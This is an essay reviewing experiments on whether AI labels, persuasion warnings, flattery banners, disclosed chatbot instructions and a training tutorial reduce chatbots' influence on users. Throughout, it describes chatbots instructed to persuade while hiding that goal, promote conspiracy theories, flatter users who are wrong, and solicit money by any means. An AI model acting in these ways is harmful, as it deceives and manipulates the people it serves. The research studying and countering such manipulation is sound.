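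The evidence from Gallegos and colleagues suggests that labeling policy arguments as AI-written will do little to make people harder to persuade. People may still want to know who wrote something, and a label lets them avoid AI-written text if they prefer. California's reminders mainly address young people's attachment to chatbots, so the research on feeling heard is more relevant to them. That research gives some reason to think that a reminder could make a chatbot's sympathy less satisfying. But the label in those experiments gave people new information, while a teenager who has talked to a companion chatbot for three hours, or a bakery owner who sees a banner reading "This chatbot is AI", usually knows already that they are talking to an AI.

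Researchers would need two experiments to settle the question. The first would vary what participants believe about the source. Everyone would talk to the same model, which would be labeled as an AI, labeled as a person, or left unlabeled. Half of the participants would hear sound arguments and half misleading ones, on matters of fact, matters of opinion and the participants' own work. Researchers would record how much participants argued back and how far their views changed, and would keep those who doubted the label in the main analysis.

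Judging by the uncertainty in Gallegos and colleagues' results, a study would need about 11,000 people, roughly seven times their sample, to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference between labels for just one kind of message.

The second experiment would suit people like the bakery owner. All participants would know from the start that they were using a chatbot, and the researchers would randomly assign some to see reminders of this when the praise or argument appears. If the reminders had no effect, it would be hard to argue that knowing the speaker is an AI protects people who already know it.

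## Does it help to be told that the AI may be trying to persuade?

Suppose the bakery owner asks about ovens on a manufacturer's website, and the chatbot recommends the most expensive one. She knows it is an AI, but she may not know that the manufacturer instructed it to sell that oven. Psychologists were already testing warnings about persuasion in 1961, with written and recorded messages.

### Forewarning before chatbots

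Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled this research in two meta-analyses. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some students that they are about to hear an argument for something like compulsory final exams, or that a message is meant to change their minds. Other students get the same message without a warning. Across 17 comparisons, the message persuaded warned people 0.38 standard deviations less than unwarned people, and the difference was in that direction in 16 of them. But warned people were still persuaded to some extent. In the seven studies that included a group who heard neither a warning nor a message, warned people ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than that group.

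Warnings worked mainly when people had something at stake. Six experiments varied the stakes, for example by telling students that a new university policy would start immediately or only years later. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered to people and by 0.01 when it didn't. The bakery owner cares a lot about her oven, so a warning ought to help her.

Wood and Quinn's explanation is that people who care about the issue use the warning to prepare objections. In two experiments that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1977, participants listed their thoughts between the warning and the message. They ended up about 0.75 standard deviations further from the speaker's position than people who had heard nothing, so the message backfired. In three other experiments, people did an unrelated task after the warning, and the warning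 had no detectable effect. A warning seems to help only when people have enough free attention to think of objections.

Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade worked about as well as warnings that named the topic and the speaker's position. Wood and Quinn also found no sign that a warning's effect depended on the strength of the message's arguments. They had so few studies that they could easily have missed such a link, but the result is weak evidence that warnings make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

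However, when researchers measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people had already moved towards the speaker's position by 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think people feel gullible when they expect to be persuaded, and that agreeing in advance spares them that feeling. The shift largely disappeared when researchers cancelled the message. So people may adjust the opinions they report to avoid looking easily persuaded, which could also affect experiments with chatbots.

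### Warning people about a chatbot

Orchinik and Rand tested warnings on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. In a general warning of only a few sentences, the researchers explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined their answers to four questions about denser housing and zoning with their choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the other experiment, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, on subjects such as the minimum wage and the death penalty. Some of them saw a specific warning, which repeated the general warning and added which side the AI would argue for.

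| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in attitude change, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, GPT-4.1 | General | 1.81 (0.74 to 2.89) |
| 15 topics, Grok 4.5 | General | 3.23 (−0.04 to 6.51) |
| 15 topics, Grok 4.5 | Specific | 3.50 (0.06 to 6.93) |

The general warning had a larger estimated effect in the Grok experiment than in the housing experiment, but the estimate was less precise and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The near miss is therefore no reason to think the warning failed there. Naming the AI's side as well had no detectable further effect, though the data are compatible with a difference of about three points in either direction. Perhaps it adds little because people can see which side a chatbot is on once it starts arguing.

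Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%) when both experiments are pooled. General trust in AI hardly fell, which they take as a sign that the warning protects specifically against political persuasion.

### A half or a quarter?

The same data also give a much smaller figure. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got 2.06 points. Attitudes in the control groups moved by 8.42 points on average, and

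$$\frac{2.06}{8.42} \approx 24\%$$

The two methods can disagree in either direction. Suppose that a warning always halves persuasion, cutting a shift of 4 points to 2 on housing and a shift of 12 points to 6 on other topics. Pooling gives more weight to precise estimates. Based on the intervals in the table, the housing estimate gets about nine times the weight of the estimate for the general warning in the Grok experiment, so the pooled reduction is 2.4 points. If the control shifts of 4 and 12 points get equal weight, they average 8, and the warning seems to remove only 30% of the persuasion. Something like this may have happened here, since the interval for the average control shift runs from 0.5 to 16.3 points, which suggests that the control groups in the two experiments moved by very different amounts.

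But pooling percentages can exaggerate a warning's effect. The Grok experiment had 15 topics and three conditions, so each average for a topic rests on only about 27 people. Suppose the warning really cuts an 8-point shift to 6 on every topic, a reduction of 25%. By chance, the control group moves 12 points on one topic and 4 on another, while warned people move 6 on both. The warning then seems to halve persuasion on the first topic and increase it by half on the second. A plain average of the two would be zero, but pooling gives more weight to estimates that look more precise. Calculating each percentage means dividing by the control group's shift, which also divides the error. The first topic's estimate therefore looks at least three times as precise and gets at least nine times the weight, so the pooled reduction comes out at 40% or more. The housing experiment had far larger groups,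 so this problem affects it less.

The 8.42-point shift in the control group probably includes some drift of extreme answers back towards the middle, which the warning can't prevent. If 2 of those points were drift, the warning would have removed 2.06 of the 6.42 points due to persuasion, or about a third.

Orchinik and Rand show convincingly that the warning reduced reported attitude change, but the reduction could be anywhere from about a quarter to about a half. Some of it may be because warned people didn't want to admit that the AI had changed their minds. The donation choice would be a useful check on this, but it makes up only a fifth of the housing outcome.

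### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gives a less biased percentage. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each talk to a version of GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies on which an earlier study had found AI relatively persuasive. The chatbot always argued for the policy, whatever the participant thought of it, so supporters' and opponents' drift towards the middle should largely cancel out.

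Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a specified position, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide this goal. Their attitudes moved by 6.3 points.

The label result shows whether it helps to remind people of something they already know, a question most research on disclosure leaves open. In every group, labelled or not, at least 98% of participants said they had talked to an AI. The banner that stayed on screen throughout the labelled conversations very probably changed persuasion by no more than about two points in either direction.

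People who saw the instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported more counterarguing. They also kept chatting slightly longer than people who saw no disclosure, so they hadn't just stopped listening. This fits the older explanation of forewarning. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing after they measured attitudes, so people who had resisted the chatbot may have remembered arguing more than they did.

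We don't know which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose would make most people suspicious, and Orchinik and Rand's general warning had nothing so alarming in it. We also don't know whether people became more discerning. The estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies, after a statistical adjustment that pulls the separate estimates towards their average, and the experiment didn't compare sound arguments with misleading ones. It is reasonable to discount an advocate's arguments somewhat, but disclosure might also halve the effect of a chatbot that a health service used to explain a good policy.

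It is also unclear who would show people the instructions. Participants who saw them judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has good reason to describe its chatbot in softer terms. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Anyone, including a school or the company that runs the chatbot, can issue a general warning like Orchinik and Rand's, but people who see it above every conversation may well stop reading it.

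### When the AI helps people write

Warnings were much less effective in experiments on writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

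Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. One group wrote unaided. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

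The suggestions moved opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, or a little under 12 points out of 100. They had more effect than the list of arguments, and they shifted opinions even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words.

The other experiment tested whether warnings help. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,097 people, and weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the biased suggestions. The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinions. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

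The experiment may have been too small to detect a partial benefit from the warning. It had at least four conditions, so on average each had at most about 274 people. By the usual rule of thumb, groups of that size can detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. If the suggestions moved people by 0.45 points and answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, a warning that halved the shift would make a difference of only 0.19 standard deviations. But measuring opinions beforehand makes the comparison more precise than this calculation suggests, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither approach "made any dent", so there may not even have been a trend in the right direction.

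The warning's wording is another possible reason. Dolan describes a warning about the tool's bias, but Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A reader of such a notice might look for wrong dates and not notice that every suggestion opposes the death penalty. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

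### Correcting beliefs afterwards

Telling people afterwards worked much better for Costello and colleagues, whose chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories. They had already mentioned in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate, but this vague notice evidently didn't stop the chatbots that promoted the theories from raising belief in them. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted their theory about as unbiased as the one that argued against it.

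The correction was a written notice followed by a rebuttal of the false claims by a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and the persuading chatbot's instructions. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The persuading chatbot raised this to 99%, and the correction brought it down to 10%. On average, belief ended 5.8 points below its starting level in one experiment and 3.2 points below in another.

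In the last experiment, everyone had the corrective conversation, including people whose first chatbot had argued against the theory. The conversation reversed the effect of the misleading chatbots and preserved the effect of the accurate ones. A second chatbot that simply argued against conspiracy theories would produce much the same pattern, so these results aren't clear evidence of discernment.

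Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people only that the suggestions had been biased, whereas Costello and colleagues also gave their participants reasons to reject particular claims. This probably explains most of the difference in results. Someone who learns that her writing assistant was biased towards standardised tests still remembers the arguments for them, and has already used some of them in her own essay.

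### Why a warning might work in one case and not another

Timing can't be the whole reason some warnings fail, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned people in advance, as the successful experiments did. They wonder whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestions. That might help writers, but Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though it appeared only before the conversation.

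Judging by both the older research and the Grok experiment, making a warning more specific makes little difference in a debate. The opponent's position is obvious, so people need only a general warning to know what to resist. Specificity could matter more with writing assistants, because a writer who sees one plausible phrase at a time may not notice which side the suggestions favor, and then she can't correct for it. A warning that named that side might help her, even though it added nothing for Orchinik and Rand's participants.

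The opportunity to reply doesn't seem essential either. Participants in the old experiments usually just read or listened, and warnings still protected them, but they had time to think of objections. People writing an essay are busy with their own sentences, much like the participants who were given an unrelated task after a warning. They also see the biased phrases as possible ways to finish their own thoughts, so they have no opponent to argue with. This explanation fits the results better than the other available ones, though nobody seems to have tested it on chatbots.

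Williams-Ceci offers another explanation, that people infer their opinions from what they have written, or adjust their opinions to match it. A warning about the AI would not address this, because the evidence people rely on is their own essay. This explanation doesn't easily account for why opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, unless the suggestions influenced their writing less directly.

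To separate these explanations, researchers could have people either debate a chatbot or write an essay with an assistant that completes their sentences, using the same one-sided claims in both, and warn half of each group. If the warning reduced persuasion by about 0.25 standard deviations in the debate, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, and had no effect in the essay, about 2,000 people would be enough to detect the difference. Giving some of the debaters a distracting task would show whether attention explains the difference. Warning some of the writers which side the assistant favors would test whether they otherwise miss the bias.

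## Does it help to be told that the AI flatters?

A warning about persuasion prepares people for an opponent. When a bakery owner pastes her plan into a chatbot and it calls the plan brilliant, she sees no opponent because the chatbot agrees with her. Several experiments test whether people discount this kind of agreement after a warning.

### What flattery does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from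 their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

| Experiment | People | Flattery's effect on feeling in the right | Flattery's effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
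| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These differences are between people the AI flattered and people it criticised, so the criticism may explain part of each difference. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

The effects persisted when Cheng and colleagues controlled for how familiar participants were with AI. This doesn't show whether familiarity protects people, because random assignment should already have made the flattered and criticised groups about equally familiar with AI. Testing for protection requires checking whether flattery affects familiar users less. The researchers did look for traits that changed the size of the effect, and they highlight two, liking AI and seeing the adviser as objective, each of which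 made flattery more convincing in one experiment.

In the second experiment, labelling the replies as coming from an AI or a human made no detectable difference to how people judged the quarrel, although they trusted the supposed AI less and thought its replies were worse. A machine-like tone didn't weaken flattery's effect on those judgements either. These results are some evidence against the idea that flattery works because people picture a sympathetic person behind the words.

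Flattery affects political views too. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, each with more than 1,000 Americans. Participants discussed issues such as gun control or abortion with a chatbot. Their attitudes became more extreme and more certain when the researchers had told the chatbot to validate participants' views, and less extreme and less certain when they had told it to disagree. Participants tended to see the validating chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

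In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. As in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the validation.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policies with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one that put accuracy first to one that agreed even when the facts were against it. People changed their opinions about as often with every version, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who used the ordinary model, and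 they found it less respectful and less satisfying.

### Flattering advice can still be informative

Those experiments mostly compare chatbots that researchers instructed to behave in different ways. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) instead measured how an ordinary chatbot affects people's choices compared with no chatbot. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary AI or a more sycophantic version, or went straight to the decision.

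The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, or about 62 for and 38 against in every hundred. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. Of 249 academics asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

The more sycophantic version weakened this convergence but didn't leave people detectably further apart than having no chat did. People also found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

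Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose a chatbot rates every business plan two points too high out of ten. A user who expects this subtracts two points and gets an accurate rating. If a new version adds three points, she still subtracts two and overrates her plan by one. This would explain why ordinary flattery did little harm while extra flattery had some effect. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less.

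That gives some support to the claim that understanding protects people, because the users seem to be doing roughly what someone who understood the chatbot would do. But nobody assigned people to use AI weekly, and those who do may differ in other ways. Convergence could also occur without any discounting. A participant who has thought only of reasons for her choice may learn more from 38 opposing arguments than from 62 supporting arguments she mostly knew already. Conlon and Schwardmann tested for this and found no evidence that opposing arguments mattered more, but their test relied on correlations between conversations and choices.

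Their results don't necessarily conflict with the others. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments either. For their live chats, Cheng and colleagues told the chatbot to take the user's side, although it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. The decisions also differ in how personal they are. Someone who has just read about an investment task has little pride at stake in her first hunch, whereas the bakery owner may have dreamed about her bakery for years.

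### Banners that warn about flattery

The most direct test of a warning comes from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o, using much the same set-up as the live chat above. Everyone got a flattering chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. What varied was a banner that stayed above the chat:

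- One group saw no banner.
- Another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A third read that the chatbot was AI and that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The last group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with no banner. Brackets show 95% intervals for the bottom two outcomes. A helpful banner would make people feel less in the right and more willing to repair the relationship.

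| Outcome | AI banner | Flattery banner | Flattery and harm banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's integrity | No detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
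| Willingness to repair | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI probably gave people little new information. People who saw no banner may well have known they were talking to an AI, as nearly everyone did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, so this comparison measures the effect of reminding people rather than telling them for the first time.

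The flattery banners made people think less of the chatbot, but didn't reliably change how they saw their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can still influence people who think less of it, and that warnings may give people a false sense of protection.

This may be right, but the table is weaker evidence for a gap than it looks. The flattery banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and feeling in the right by 0.08. These effects are almost the same size, though only the first is statistically significant. The banners had small effects on nearly everything, and some just passed the threshold for significance while others just missed it. Willingness to repair fits the idea of a gap better, since the harm banner's estimated effect on it was almost exactly zero.

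The researchers had also decided in advance that an interval would count as evidence of no meaningful difference only if it excluded any benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Three of the four intervals for the flattery banners in the bottom two rows fail this test because they extend to benefits of 0.17 to 0.20.

### How much of the flattery could a banner have removed?

Whether 0.08 is small depends on how much flattery was doing in the first place. Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't measure this, because everyone in their experiment talked to the flattering chatbot. But the similar live chat by Cheng and colleagues gives an idea. Flattered people there felt more in the right by about one point on the seven-point scale, and the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the difference was

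$$\frac{1.03}{1.62} \approx 0.64 \text{ standard deviations}$$

The comparison group used a chatbot that criticised them, so some of the 0.64 difference may have come from criticism rather than flattery. If flattery caused all of it, the banner's reduction of 0.08 removed about an eighth of flattery's effect. If half came from the criticism, flattery added only 0.32, and the banner removed a quarter. If the banner's reduction was 0.19, the far end of the interval, it removed more than half of that 0.32.

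For willingness to repair, the same calculation gives a total difference of only about 0.26 standard deviations, perhaps half of it due to flattery. A warning that removed a third of flattery's effect would have changed the outcome by about 0.04 standard deviations, which the experiment had no real chance of detecting.

The banners almost certainly didn't cancel the effect of the flattery, but they may have reduced it modestly. A reduction of a quarter would roughly match the lower of two estimates of how much Orchinik and Rand's warning weakened the effect of political arguments.

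Other experiments give more support to the idea of a gap between how people perceive the AI and how much it influences them. Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) tested a written warning and a video in which the AI validated other people. The pooled effect on how objective people thought the AI was (−0.23) was several times the effect on their attitudes (−0.04). Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), which found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

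### Why praise might survive a warning

People may enjoy praise before they have time to judge it, which could explain why Fogg and Nass's students responded to a computer's praise even when they knew it was random. In *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found that when flattery had an obvious selfish motive, people judged the flatterer less favourably once they thought about it. But their first, favourable reaction persisted, and it influenced what they did later more than the considered judgement did.

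The banner results partly fit this. Ibrahim and colleagues found that neither flattery banner reduced people's sense that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them, although both reduced trust. But Chan and Sengupta studied people's opinions of the flatterer, whereas the bakery owner's problem is her opinion of her bakery. People also have time to think when they rate whether they were in the right in a quarrel. If they had discounted the chatbot's support on reflection, that rating should have fallen too.

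Another possibility is that people don't experience agreement as flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either drifted towards their opinion or stayed balanced, in a warm or a neutral tone. In written comments, participants described the chatbot's agreement as confirmation of their views rather than as manipulation. Agreement made the warm chatbot seem less authentic and reduced people's trust in it, but it made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and increased their trust. So people can be suspicious of overdone friendliness without any warning, but they may not suspect a chatbot that agrees with them in a neutral tone.

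It is reasonable to take a chatbot's agreement as confirmation, because a chatbot presumably agrees more often with people who are right, but it is hard to judge how much more often. Suppose the bakery owner is 60% sure of her plan and believes that the chatbot would praise 90% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. Its praise should then raise her confidence to 77%. If a banner convinces her that it would praise 70% of bad plans, the same praise should raise her confidence only to 66%.

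By this account, a warning should work if it changes the user's estimate of how often the chatbot flatters by enough. The banner in the experiment said that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, which is true of any adviser, and didn't say how often. Someone who raised her estimate from 40% to 45% would believe the warning and still end up at 75%. Even Chandra and colleagues' ideal user, who knew exactly how the chatbot flattered, had to work out how often it did so.

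The third-person effect could also contribute, if a user thinks that she, unlike others, has earned the praise. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this too, and compare the banners to health warnings, which people tend to ignore unless they feel personally at risk. The effect would explain why warnings can lower ratings of the chatbot without changing people's opinion of themselves. Ye, Kraut and Rathje's video showed the AI validating other people, so a viewer could conclude that those people deserved it less than she does.

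A user would find it harder to dismiss a demonstration that used her own quarrel. Naveed and Fain tested chatbots on pairs of stories that told the same quarrel from opposite sides, and counted how often a chatbot told both people they were in the right. A user could do the same by retelling her quarrel as the other person would. If the chatbot takes the other side as readily as it took hers, she has evidence that it was flattering her in this particular case.

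The last explanation is that a warning doesn't supply the information the chatbot leaves out. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If a user asks about an argument with her sister, a warning that the chatbot may take her side doesn't tell her what her sister would say. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts did more than validation to make attitudes extreme.

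### Why warnings seem to work better against argument

Older research suggests that warnings work by prompting people to think of objections. If so, they would be much less useful against flattery than against arguments. A warned participant whose opinion is challenged by an AI wants to keep it and can use her reasons for it as objections, but one who is flattered has to argue against herself and, if she succeeds, give up a belief she likes. Tomaino's finding that people argue back less with an AI may not matter much here either, since few people would argue with praise from anyone.

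If this is right, which way the AI pushes matters much more than the subject. Marvel and Ju's result is some evidence for this, because their participants were discussing politics and warnings still didn't reduce the effect of sycophancy.

A warning about persuasion also implies that somebody has a motive. Orchinik and Rand told people that models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information". The flattery banners didn't explain why a chatbot would agree with people who are wrong. A reader might attribute it to politeness, which is easier to forgive than an attempt to manipulate her. Mentioning that companies train chatbots on users' approval would supply a motive but lengthen the warning.

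But part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured their results. In Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment, the warning reduced attitude change by 1.81 points out of 100. If attitudes there had a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 0.07 standard deviations, close to the flattery banner's 0.08. The housing result was statistically significant and the banner's wasn't, mainly because Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes before the conversation as well as after it, which removes most of the variation that comes from people's existing attitudes. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much people felt they were in the right only after the conversation.

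This can't explain everything. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a political chatbot's instructions, persuasion fell by half, and the flattery experiment was large enough to detect an effect of that size. But nobody in the flattery experiment saw the chatbot's instructions. Telling users that their chatbot was instructed to approve of whatever they had done might affect them far more than telling them that chatbots sometimes agree too readily.

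### An experiment to compare them

A fair comparison would use the same task, the same kind of warning and the same measure for praise and criticism. Participants could each write a one-page plan for a small business. They would estimate the chance that a panel of experienced owners would rank it in the better half of the plans, and bet part of a bonus on the answer. Then they would discuss the plan with a chatbot, and estimate and bet again. The bet matters because people might otherwise report lower confidence just to avoid looking gullible.

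The researchers would randomly assign the chatbot to praise or criticise the plan, whatever its quality, with about the same number of claims either way. Another group would get a balanced assessment, which would show how much of the difference between the first two groups comes from praise and how much from criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments with a similar neutral comparison, in which the AI presents several perspectives without taking a side.

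Half of the participants would read beforehand that the chatbot may give a one-sided assessment. The warning would use the same words for praise and criticism, so any difference in its effect would come from whether the chatbot praised or criticized. If warnings depend on people's ability to think of objections, the warning should make criticism less persuasive and leave praise about as persuasive as before. If people simply correct for a biased source, it should make both less persuasive.

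The panel also judges every plan, and some of the praise would be deserved. A warning that helped people tell deserved praise from flattery would lower confidence among people with weak plans without changing it among people with strong ones.

Two added conditions would help separate the explanations. Some participants could discuss a stranger's plan instead of their own. If the warning made praise less convincing for a stranger's plan but not for their own, people would seem to be exempting themselves from the warning. Other participants could see the chatbot's actual instructions, to test whether the banners were worded too mildly to work.

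Comparing the warning's effect for praise with its effect for criticism takes many people, because each effect is itself a difference between two groups. The usual rule of thumb is about 32/d² people in each of the four groups, where d is the difference between the two effects in standard deviations. If the effect is 0.1 standard deviations larger for criticism than for praise, detecting that takes about 3,200 people per group, or 12,800 in all. Measuring confidence before the chat as well as after would reduce this number. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the total is multiplied by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which brings it to about 4,600.

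## Does it help to be taught how language models are trained?

A lesson on how language models are trained can explain why a chatbot would agree with people who are wrong, which the flattery banners didn't do. If understanding protects people, those who have just taken the lesson should be harder to persuade than those who haven't.

### Playing the part of a language model

Fan and colleagues tested this with LLMimic, their tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people take the role of a language model through its three stages of training. Players first choose the next word of a text from several candidates, then answer requests by imitating sample answers, and finally pick whichever of two acceptable answers would get the higher score from the reward model. A display shows how their error or reward changes after each choice, and an AI tutor answers questions.

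The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play LLMimic or to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o:

- One asked for a donation to Save the Children.
- One tried to get money out of the participant by any means, without naming a cause. OpenAI had devised this task to test how manipulative its models are.
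- One helped the participant book three nights in a New York hotel, and gave priority to certain hotels marked "Featured".

Fan and colleagues counted the persuasion as successful if the participant paid anything or chose the promoted hotel.

| Task | Success after the video | Success after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Money solicitation | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
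| Hotel booking | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

After adjusting for the task and for participants' backgrounds, they found that the tutorial lowered the odds of success by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 42% fewer people gave in. In the solicitation task, 32.4% of the video group paid. An odds ratio of 0.58 would change that to

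$$\frac{0.324}{0.676} \times 0.58 \approx 0.28, \qquad \frac{0.28}{1 + 0.28} \approx 22\%$$

This only illustrates what the overall effect would mean for that task. In the actual task, 26.2% of the tutorial group paid, and none of the three tasks showed a significant effect on its own.

The overall effect is not very secure either. A simple comparison of 59.4% with 48.2% gives a p-value of about .06. Part of that gap arose because slightly more of the tutorial group happened to get the solicitation task, where the chatbot rarely succeeded. With the same mix of tasks in both groups, the gap would be about 9 points instead of 11. Adjusting for people's backgrounds is legitimate, but a result that is significant only after adjustment could easily disappear in a second experiment.

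By a standard conversion, an odds ratio of 0.58 is about 0.3 standard deviations. That is slightly larger than the effect Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got by showing people a political chatbot's instructions, but the interval runs from almost zero to about 0.6. No group made the same choices without a chatbot, and some people would have given to Save the Children or picked the promoted hotel anyway, so we can't tell what share of the chatbots' influence the tutorial removed.

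### Was it the understanding?

LLMimic covers more than training. In the first stage, Fan and colleagues included examples of manipulative language. In the second, players wrote persuasive messages about losing weight, using appeals to logic and credibility. In the third, they saw how a model can use emotional appeals and tailor a message to its reader. So players also learned which tactics a model might use and that it might try to persuade them. A warning of a few sentences can reduce persuasion, so knowing that a model might try to persuade them could explain the whole effect.

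The comparison group's task was also much more passive. People who have just spent a quarter of an hour making choices and getting feedback may be more alert in the next task, whatever the game was about. However, the comparison group's video discussed the limits of AI, and trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points out of seven in both groups. If the video made people a little more careful, the experiment underestimates the tutorial's effect.

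Fan and colleagues told participants that they would not lose any real money, but asked them to act as if they would. Someone who has just learned about persuasive AI may guess that the researchers hope to see her resist, and she loses nothing by refusing to hand over imaginary money. Someone who has watched a history video might not make the same guess.

Fan and colleagues had everyone rate their own AI literacy on ten statements. The tutorial group scored 55.2 out of 70 and the video group 51.4, with the largest difference on "I can explain how AI is trained and modeled from tons of data". But people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, though we would expect them to be if understanding AI helped people resist. Literacy statistically accounted for almost none of the tutorial's effect, and trust in AI didn't account for it either.

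This is only weak evidence against the claim. People are poor judges of their own understanding, and someone who has just finished a tutorial on training will naturally agree that she can explain it. A multiple-choice test like Tully and colleagues' would have measured understanding better.

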